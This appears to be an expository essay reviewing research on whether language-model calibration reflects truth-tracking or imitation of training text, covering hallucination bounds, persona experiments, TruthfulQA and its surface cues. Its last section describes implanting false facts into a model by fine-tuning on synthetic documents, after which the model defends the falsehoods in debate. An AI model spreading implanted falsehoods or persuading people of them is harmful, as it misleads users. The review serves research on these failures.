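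An imitator of real texts would not necessarily fall in the middle row. If each writer had a 70% chance of being right on every question, and writers made their mistakes independently, the leading answer among enough writers would be true on nearly all the questions, and an imitator would be underconfident. It would be calibrated only if most writers shared the same wrong answer on 30 of the 100 questions. Writers copy one another, so shared errors are common, but nothing makes them occur at exactly this rate. For base models to be calibrated at every level of confidence, the rate would also have to be right for answers with a 50% share, a 90% share, and so on. Disagreement among texts is therefore not a very convincing explanation of good calibration on trivia.

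### Divided texts and imperfect recall

A model can also have 70% confidence when the texts all agree. Suppose only a few texts mention the year a certain bridge opened, and all of them give 1932. After training, the model might assign 70% to 1932 and divide the rest between 1931 and 1934. A perfect imitator of those texts would assign 100% to 1932. The model's confidence here reflects how well it has retained the answer, not disagreement among the texts.

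The loss then tends to make this kind of confidence accurate. A model might retain 100 facts about equally well and have 70% confidence in its leading answer to each. Raising that confidence would reduce the loss if the answers agreed with the texts on 85 of the facts, and lowering it would reduce the loss if they agreed on 50. Training therefore favors 70% confidence when the answers agree with the texts on about 70. If the texts are true on these facts, the model will also be right on about 70, and this doesn't depend on a lucky rate of shared errors.

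Imperfect recall of mostly true text therefore seems a better explanation of the trivia results than divided opinion. This changes the deflationary reading somewhat, because a model with imperfect recall isn't strictly a distributional mimic. The texts give 1932 every time and the model doesn't. But its calibration still comes from predicting text, and it would be just as confident about a false date repeated in the same number of texts.

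Neither a reliability diagram nor repeated sampling can distinguish the two sources of uncertainty. In both cases, about 35 of 50 samples give the leading answer. Telling them apart requires either knowing what the texts say or having the model predict two writers' answers at once. Independent writers would often differ in the divided case but not in the other.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that current models aren't ideal imitators. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, they gave models prompts that determine how likely each continuation should be, such as the toss of a fair coin or a roll of two dice. Even in simple settings, the best models didn't match these probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini often favored whichever option the prompt mentioned first, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B often favored the second, regardless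 of how likely the options were.

This is evidence against the idea that a language model simply reproduces proportions. It isn't evidence for truth-tracking, because a preference based on word order doesn't depend on the facts either. It is also consistent with the calibration theorem, which requires only that confidence match agreement with the text on average over many questions. A model can meet that requirement and still be wrong about the proportions for a particular coin.

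### Errors from error-free text

Imperfect information causes false answers even if every training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for an idealized, unchanging world where each document states at most one fact. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about what a certain Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where and why. By contrast, a model could verify a statement such as 572 < 120523 without having seen it before.

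Calibration has a slightly different meaning in their paper. A model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with a given probability appear in natural text with that probability on average. For such models they derive a lower bound on the rate of false statements, which holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text:

$$\text{false statements} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

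Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by $n$.

1. The share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. This is a classical result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the documents in a large sample state a fact that occurs nowhere else in it, then about 20% of new documents will state a fact that the sample doesn't contain.
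2. A calibrated model must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for statements that it has never seen.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

For a perfectly calibrated model with a million training documents and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 20% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%. The number of facts that the model saw once only indicates how many other facts the training text left out, so the facts it gets wrong needn't be the ones it saw once.

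Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher, by describing a simple algorithm that nearly meets it. The algorithm memorizes the training facts and repeats one of them at random 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it outputs a random statement it hasn't seen. With high probability it is very nearly calibrated, although its probabilities depend only on whether a statement was in the training text.

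*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made calibration worse but in some cases halved the rate of false statements. A developer who wants fewer false statements may therefore have a reason to make calibration worse.

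Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare generating statements with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random plausible falsehoods. One can turn any language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible falsehoods. In the simplest version, without questions, the bound is

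$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate, $V$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold.

The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above the threshold of $1/|E|$, so accepting many falsehoods means that the model also generates many. If it rejects a true statement, that statement lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put as much probability below the threshold as the text does. There are few true statements, and those below the threshold can together receive at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability, so the rest must go to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because true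 and false statements each make up half of the judge's test.

Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, a calibrated model generates false birthdays at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, of the time. For arbitrary facts in general, the analysis gives an error rate of at least about the share of facts seen once in training. As an example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

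Falsehoods are still avoidable. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never produce one, but it also wouldn't match the distribution of text. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues likewise say that models can abstain when uncertain. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still traces the initial pressure toward false statements to next-word prediction.

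These theorems assume that the training text contains no errors, so they concern imperfect information rather than texts that disagree. For the dispute about calibration, they mainly show that a base model can be calibrated and still say false things, because matching the text can require it to produce falsehoods at a predictable rate.

### Does calibration require information about the facts?

A defender of the truth-tracking reading can reply that the answer key lists facts, not texts. On this view, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on that key must have some information about the facts, wherever it came from.

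This is false as a claim about calibration alone, as the earlier example of Model A showed. Kalai and Vempala would call its constant 60% confidence "trivially calibrated".

The reply is stronger if the model is calibrated and its confidence also varies. For a perfectly calibrated model with overall accuracy $a$ and confidence $u$, the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = a(1-a) - \text{Var}(u),$$

so the variance of the confidence measures how far the model improves on a constant forecast. Model B, with its confidences of 90% and 30%, has a variance of 0.09. Subtracting this from Model A's score of 0.24 gives Model B's 0.15. To achieve this, a model needs information that distinguishes the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. The AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.9 in the experiments on ordinary questions show that real models have some. The answers themselves are evidence of information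 too, since nobody gets hundreds of open-ended trivia questions right by luck.

The defender is right that these models have information about the facts, but text prediction with imperfect recall would supply it. If a model has retained half of the answers well and half poorly, and its training texts were true, strength of recall alone could produce Model B's scores. The lack of correlation between calibration error and accuracy in base models fits this explanation. If calibration measured how much a model knew about the world, we would expect more accurate models to be better calibrated.

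In the example of the 100 questions, the imitator's confidence stays at 70% whether the leading answers are true on 95 questions or on 40, so it is informative about the facts only to the extent that the texts are. Someone could still count this as truth-tracking by arguing that the two cases aren't equally realistic, because people usually check things before writing them down, and so the facts influence which texts exist a good deal. That is a claim about how the training text came about, and no calibration score can confirm it.

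## The case that imitating text can teach a model what is true

To imitate text well, a model may have to represent which statements are true, because that information helps it predict what comes next. A page with one error is more likely to contain others, and reliable pages often resemble one another. A single rule can also produce the true answers to many different problems, while mistakes often follow no rule. Each of these regularities makes it somewhat useful for a model to treat true and false statements differently. Most of the evidence comes from small or artificial experiments, because in those researchers know exactly which statements are false.

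### How truth can help prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give the simplest version of the argument. Suppose every document makes two statements about unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In a fraction $\rho$ of the documents both statements are true, and in the rest both answers are random. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores whether the first statement is true can only give the correct second answer a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first statement against its memory knows which kind of document it is reading. It can then be nearly certain of the second answer in a true document and spread its probability widely in a false one. If there are very many possible answers, this reduces the loss on the second answer by an average of

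$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is one bit when half the documents are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer model learned to distinguish true documents from false ones even when 99% of the documents were true. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second answer even in false documents. After around 7,500 batches, it began to distinguish the two kinds of document, and its probability for the correct answer fell in the false ones. Training therefore rewarded the model for recognizing one falsehood and expecting another. Meta's Llama 3 8B behaves similarly. When it completed a statement about which language someone speaks, its probability for the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

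Whether falsehoods cluster this way in real text is less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a merger fell through contains a "false" event, so the clustering may only show that some articles mention more things that didn't happen. The artificial documents also make the problem easier than it is in practice, because the true answer is always the most frequent one for its subject and the errors are random.

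### The persona hypothesis

An older, more detailed version of the idea concerns who wrote the text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call each source, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, an agent. No agent is right about everything, so a model can't learn the truth by copying just one. But agents who tend to be truthful may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call a cluster of such agents a persona. They hypothesize that a model infers a persona from the context and continues as that persona would, and that it can do this only if truthful agents have features in common.

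Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, an early assistant built on a Llama model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. They trained a probe to predict from Alpaca's activations, before it began to answer, whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%, better than guessing. That fits the hypothesis, but the probe, like P(IK), predicts from the question alone and may similarly have picked up which questions were hard. Topic doesn't fully explain the result, since the probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories. They think the activations probably encode the question's style or a false presupposition in it.

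The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't influence personality shouldn't help the model answer a question about weather and climate. They also trained versions on false answers and on two ordinary question sets, and added a test on 83 misconceptions from BIG-Bench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, as judged by the researchers themselves.

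| Fine-tuning data | New TruthfulQA questions | BIG-Bench misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Practice at answering questions can't explain the gain in truthfulness, because training on ordinary question sets made Alpaca less truthful. Truthfulness also improved on categories left out of training, and training on a quarter of the questions worked about as well as training on all of them. This suggests that fine-tuning changed which answers Alpaca gave more than it changed the information stored in the model.

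Alpaca may instead have simply learned to deny things, since many TruthfulQA questions presuppose something false and "no" is often right. The BIG-Bench test was meant to check for such shortcuts, and the gain there was only five points, well within the margin of error. The loss of more than 23 points after training on false answers was clear. So the experiment is better evidence that untruthfulness spreads from one topic to another than that truthfulness does.

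### Personas in artificial arithmetic

To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues controlled the training data by training small models from scratch on equations they made up. They invented arithmetic operators with two interpretations each and chose one at random to count as true. For example, the true result of an operator on 3 and 2 might be 5 (addition) and the false result 1 (subtraction). Each equation began with the name of the agent who "wrote" it.

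In one version of the data, a truthful group of agents used the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators and untruthful about others, so there was no truthful group. Both versions included four newcomers who used only three of the four operators. The experiment tested how the model would complete a newcomer's equation containing the fourth operator.

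When the data included a truthful group, the model gave true answers for the newcomer who had been truthful so far and false answers for the one who had been untruthful. Without such a group, the model's answers showed no clear pattern. It gave false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the established agent most like that newcomer used the false interpretation of the fourth operator.

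This supports the claim that truthful agents must have something in common. But the researchers chose at random which interpretation counted as true, so the model learned that certain agents agree with each other. It would have learned this equally well from a group of agents that made the same mistakes. Further probes suggested that the model computed both the true and the false answer for every agent and then selected one. Such a model has the true answer available but gives it only when it predicts that the speaker is truthful.

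### Which sources a model believes

A model that can recognize a reliable kind of source might also learn more from it when documents disagree. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person's biographies came in two styles, which gave conflicting details (birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer). Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both styles, then measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the first style's detail than to the second's. A model with no preference would score 50%.

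| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% |

The preferences are modest, but matching the style of the test sentences doesn't explain them. When those sentences read like a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper's details to the novel's 64.8% of the time. Within one family of models, the larger ones preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

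Li and colleagues suspected that models favor newspapers because newspapers agree more often with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers and varied how often other biographies confirmed each newspaper's claims. The model had no preference between newspapers with equal support, but it favored a newspaper with more support, even about people whose details nothing else confirmed. Equal support also erased the original preference for newspapers over novels, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

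*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with meaningless tags. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that assigned aliases to famous people, and on questions and answers about those aliases. Statements with one tag always matched the answers, and statements with the other tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements without questions. It relied more on those with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new data rewarded it for doing so. The difference was small but statistically significant.

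Relying on such a reputation can also mislead the model. In a variant where the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more than true statements from the usually unreliable one.

Both experiments fine-tuned models on artificial text, so they only suggest what happens in pretraining. If the same thing happens there, a model could give some documents more weight than others, and its answers could be better than a plain count of the texts would allow. The weight would still depend on how well a document agrees with other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could meet that test as well as facts do.

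### The argument from compression

The argument from compression doesn't require recognizable sources. A predictor that gives a text probability $p$ can be used to store it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the loss also shortens the stored text. An ideal compressor would minimize

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

the length of the model plus the length of the data once the model is known. Correct answers to thousands of arithmetic problems follow from a few rules, which a model can store once. Random errors follow from no rule, so the model has to store them one at a time. A learner with limited capacity should therefore favor the correct answers, unless the errors also follow a compact rule.

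On this argument, truth has an advantage because imitation is imperfect. If a corpus answers every problem once correctly and once wrongly, a perfect predictor will give the correct answer a probability of exactly 50%, however messy the errors are. Under the persona hypothesis, by contrast, good imitation requires a representation of truth.

Krestnikov designed the experiments described earlier with this argument in mind. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against one coherent false rule. On a second corpus, the shares were 59.4% and 50.1%. These results fit the simplest form of the argument, but not the stronger prediction that truth should gain more as the false system becomes harder to compress.

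In the first version of his paper, he claimed support for this prediction. He increased the number of false rules for each type of problem, choosing among them at random, and compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Going from one rule to two raised the score from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability went from 47.9% to 47.8%. The score rose only because the two wrong answers split their probability. In another experiment, he kept a single false rule and increased the number of constants it needed from 1 to 64. The prediction was that the correct answer's share would rise, but in the 86-million-parameter model it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

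Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims: that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system, that this preference appears at every model size, and that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance. He now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they have measured.

That 55.6% comes from the narrower false rule mentioned earlier, the one exception among the single-rule errors. It added the same number to the first multiplication in a derivation and left the remaining steps correct. At 3.5 million parameters the share was higher, at 62.6%. His experiments therefore don't show that every consistent false rule goes unfiltered. Perhaps an error that breaks only one step is harder to sustain than one that runs through the whole derivation, but the experiments don't test this.

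### Errors the model can predict

In a later experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were by changing only how the wrong answer for each problem was chosen, keeping the set of possible wrong answers the same. In the learnable condition, a digit visible in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts was added to the correct product. In another condition, the choice followed a formula too complicated for the models to learn. The table gives the correct answer's share on problems that the models hadn't seen in training. A model that only imitated its training text would score about 50% in every row but the last.

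| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the model never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By one visible digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one false rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The formula-based errors also follow a rule, but the models treated them like random errors. The result seems to depend on whether a model can learn the rule.

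The 43% doesn't show that the model preferred falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer held 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the corpus would have used. Its overall share fell below 50% because the model also gave a good deal of probability to other wrong answers. The saved data can't show whether the model moved toward the false system or just became less sure of the correct answer. In either case, correct answers lost their small advantage once the errors became predictable.

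### When errors outnumber the truth

When errors are coherent, models usually prefer the more common answer. Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million parameters on corpora where a false rule supplied more of the answers than the correct one did. When false answers outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. These percentages are shares of pairs, not probabilities, so a model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would prefer the false answer in every pair, even at 60 to 40.

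Models favor correct answers much more when the errors in their training text are random. With four different wrong answers for every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, where a model that only reproduced the corpus frequencies would have given it 20%. The other 64% went to wrong answers, or about 16% each if the model considered only the four in the corpus. The correct answer can therefore be the most probable one even when wrong answers get most of the probability in total. Such a model would be underconfident, as base models are on GSM8K after a chain of thought.

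The same division of probability affects what a model writes. When Krestnikov had 86-million-parameter models solve new problems by always choosing the most probable next token, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a coherent false rule. The gap also appeared at 12 million parameters (46.7% and 31.7%), where the share gave no sign of a preference for truth. A user who sees only the model's top answer therefore benefits when the training errors are random, even if the model only imitates its training text.

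Krestnikov's largest model has about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The advantage over random errors may also depend on a model's design, since an older type of model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%. A little evidence comes from ordinary prose rather than synthetic mathematics. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a consistent substitution that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out this consistent falsehood either.

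True statements may also have the advantage of fitting together. In some corpora, Krestnikov added checks that tied problems containing a coherent error to other kinds of task. Models then preferred the correct answer in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with 47% to 51% without the checks. He measured this only by pairs, and the added checks may have changed how many forms an error could take, so the result is suggestive at best. But it does point to a real difference between an isolated false rule and a false belief about the world, which is likely to conflict with something else in the training text.

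Prediction therefore favors truth when errors are scattered, as slips in arithmetic and misremembered dates usually are. It favors truth little or not at all when errors are systematic, as when thousands of writers copy a myth from one another. However, Krestnikov's correct and incorrect texts had the same format, so his models couldn't use differences between sources. A model trained on real text might still avoid repeating a popular myth if careful writers reject it and the model has learned to recognize their writing. That would meet part of the definition of truth-tracking, since the model would be right where common text is wrong. Recognizing careful writers wouldn't help with a misconception that newspapers and reference works repeat.

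## What the measures show when the false answer is the common one

When most texts repeat the same mistake, a model that imitates them well will repeat it too, with high confidence and nearly every time. A model that tracks the truth would answer correctly, or at least have little confidence in the common answer. Imitation and truth-tracking therefore predict very different scores on common misconceptions. But most question sets don't score these questions separately, and a model's overall score can hide how it does on them.

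### What an average can hide

Suppose a model has 90% confidence in each of its answers to 1,000 questions, 50 of which concern misconceptions.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 874 | 92% | −2 points |
| Misconceptions | 50 | 10 | 20% | +70 points |
| All | 1,000 | 884 | 88.4% | +1.6 points |

All the answers have the same confidence, so they share one ECE bin, where slight underconfidence on the 950 ordinary questions cancels more than half of the effect of the misconceptions:

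$$0.95 \times (-2) + 0.05 \times 70 = 1.6.$$

An ECE of 0.016 looks excellent. It would be compatible with perfect calibration, because accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about two points. If accuracy on the ordinary questions were 93.7%, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would vanish.

Averaging the sizes of each group's gap would give 5.4 points, which still looks moderate because misconceptions make up only 5% of the test, even though they account for 40 of the model's 116 wrong answers. The overall figure also depends on how many misconceptions the test's makers include. If half of the questions were misconceptions, the same model would be 56% accurate and have a gap of 34 points.

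The models that Kadavath and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated could therefore still be very poorly calibrated on misconceptions. Checking this requires testing them on misconceptions specifically.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of questions written to test models where the false answer is common. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that the model hasn't learned a task well enough. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, instead of 152,643. Better training should remove such errors. The second is that the false answer is likely given the model's training text, which the paper calls an imitative falsehood. GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, which many people wrongly believe. Better training on the same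 text should make such answers more common.

To build TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They discarded the questions it answered correctly every time across several samples, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

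An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, and both truthful and informative on 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This could be partly because small models often give uninformative answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow uninformative answers.

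One might object that Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, so of course it did badly. They had three replies:

- GPT-Neo/J played no part in choosing the questions, and its larger versions were also less truthful.
- When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better.
- When they reworded the questions without changing the meaning, scores stayed about the same, and the largest models still did worse than the smaller ones.

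The second result makes it unlikely that the form of the questions caused the errors. The third is what one would expect if the models had learned the misconceptions themselves. It also weakens the case for treating consistency across paraphrases as a sign of truth, because rewording a question doesn't remove a misconception the model has learned.

### What a high score means now

TruthfulQA scores no longer fall as models get larger. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), an update from the benchmark's creators, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to human performance, and finds that the highest scores now often come from the most capable models. Even base models seem to improve with size. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 66.9% on one public leaderboard in May 2026, but that score belonged to a model with only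 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to the strongest systems.

Some of the improvement comes from post-training. At a given level of general capability, base models do substantially worse on TruthfulQA than chat models. According to the 2025 update, developers may have post-trained models to do well on TruthfulQA or on questions inspired by it. A model that has learned to reject certain well-known myths may be no better at rejecting others.

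Exposure to the benchmark is another possible cause. The questions and their correct answers have been public since 2021, and web pages that discuss them could easily have ended up in later training data. Namjoo and colleagues say they can't fully separate this contamination from capability in the models they tested.

The improvement in base models counts against the simple prediction that a better imitator will repeat more myths. Larger models may have become better at recognizing careful sources, as the persona hypothesis would suggest. But people who write about a famous misconception are often correcting it. If the correction is now more common than the myth, an imitator will also give the correct answer, and the question no longer distinguishes truth-tracking from imitation.

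### Surface cues

In multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, the wording of an answer can also give away whether it is correct. In the original version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could rule them out without any knowledge of the subject, just because only one option could be right. The 2025 update therefore introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

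Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and the update presents this as evidence that they hadn't been using the trick. The evidence is fairly weak, since a guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

Namjoo and colleagues found that the new version still has cues. They trained a simple classifier to label individual answers as correct or incorrect using six features that cover negation, hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. Without seeing the questions, it was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation was by far the most useful cue, which may be hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions because the correct response to one is often a denial. This also makes the earlier worry about Alpaca more serious, since a model could raise its score by learning to deny things.

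Some other benchmarks are worse. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize made-up answers, false answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973.

(Namjoo and colleagues also cite Chandak and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between TruthfulQA answers without seeing the questions. It reached 83%. But one can often tell that a statement is false without knowing what question it answers, so not all of that score comes from surface cues.)

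To clean the benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the cues, retraining the classifier each time. Once its AUROC was within the limit they had set, they restored any pairs that didn't push it back over. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier was right only 52.2% of the time.

Cleaning changed the ranking of models only a little. Across 14 open models, the rankings on the cleaned and full sets had a correlation of 0.915. Randomly chosen sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, but 8% of them fell below 0.915. So there is no clear sign that the cues had favored some models over others, though they could still have raised every model's score.

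The effect on classifiers trained with the benchmark was larger. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognize true answers from the internal representations of existing models. They tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was long and full of negations and hedges and the true one was a bare assertion. After training on the full benchmark, five of the nine did worse than chance, and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time. Training on the cleaned set instead raised that classifier's accuracy to 45.0%. It significantly improved five of the nine and made none significantly worse. On new questions with naturally written answers, cleaning made no significant difference to any of them.

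A classifier trained on TruthfulQA to recognize true answers can learn their style instead, but this doesn't show that chat models rely on the same cues when they answer the benchmark's questions.

### Popular entities and frequent pairings

Text can also favor a false answer without expressing a misconception. A model asked who directed a film may wrongly name a famous director, or someone whose name often appears near the title. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined such errors in six models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the models about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

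These models' training text isn't accessible, so Ni and colleagues used substitutes. They measured the popularity of a person or place roughly by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. For co-occurrence, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and its answer.

Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers named someone or something more popular than the right answer, depending on the question set. Between 20% and 40% had a higher co-occurrence count than the right answer. The table gives median popularity for GPT-3.5's errors. It also gives the range across models of the correlation between confidence in wrong answers and co-occurrence, controlling for the popularity of the question and the answer.

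| | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of GPT-3.5's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Correlation of confidence with co-occurrence | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

The result on popularity is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. GPT-3.5's typical wrong answer about a film was a much more obscure director than the right one. Even if popularity had no influence, a wrong name drawn from equally popular people would be more popular than the right one about half the time, so a figure of 40% isn't very striking. The evidence is clearest for basketball, where GPT-3.5 kept naming the same few well-known cities and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

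For films and songs, models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when it often appeared alongside the subject of the question. This tendency was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter one. It did not hold for basketball, and Ni and colleagues think this is because players and cities rarely appear together. For wrong answers, the median number of articles mentioning both was one, which leaves hardly any variation for confidence to track.

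Most of these errors are probably failures of recall rather than imitative falsehoods. A film and its producer appear in the same articles because the person produced the film. Few of those articles would claim that the producer also directed it, so a perfect imitator wouldn't name the producer as the director. The model seems to have retained that the two names belong together but not how, and its confidence then partly reflects how familiar the pairing is.

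Familiarity is still a useful guide on these questions because correct answers tend to have even higher counts. When Ni and colleagues used the counts to adjust the models' confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. On a question where the most familiar pairing is a myth, the same adjustment could make the models' confidence less accurate.

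### Implanting a false fact

Wikipedia counts can only suggest what a model's training text contained. Researchers can get around this by adding text themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Only the text changed, so it caused any change in the model's answers.

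To see whether the model had only learned to repeat a claim, Slocum and colleagues tested what they call depth of belief:

1. **Generality.** They gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but didn't come up directly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate its maintenance budget.
2. **Robustness.** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
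3. **Internal representations.** They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claim.

Most of the false facts passed most of these tests. The model used them in indirect reasoning and defended them in debate, often trying to convince its opponent. Its internal representations of them mostly resembled those of true statements. But a stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, identified most of them, though not the most plausible. The probe may have relied partly on quirks of the artificial documents. Larger models from several families adopted the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones.

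False claims that contradicted basic knowledge took hold least well. The model fine-tuned on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before fine-tuning was a fairly good predictor of how well the claim took hold.

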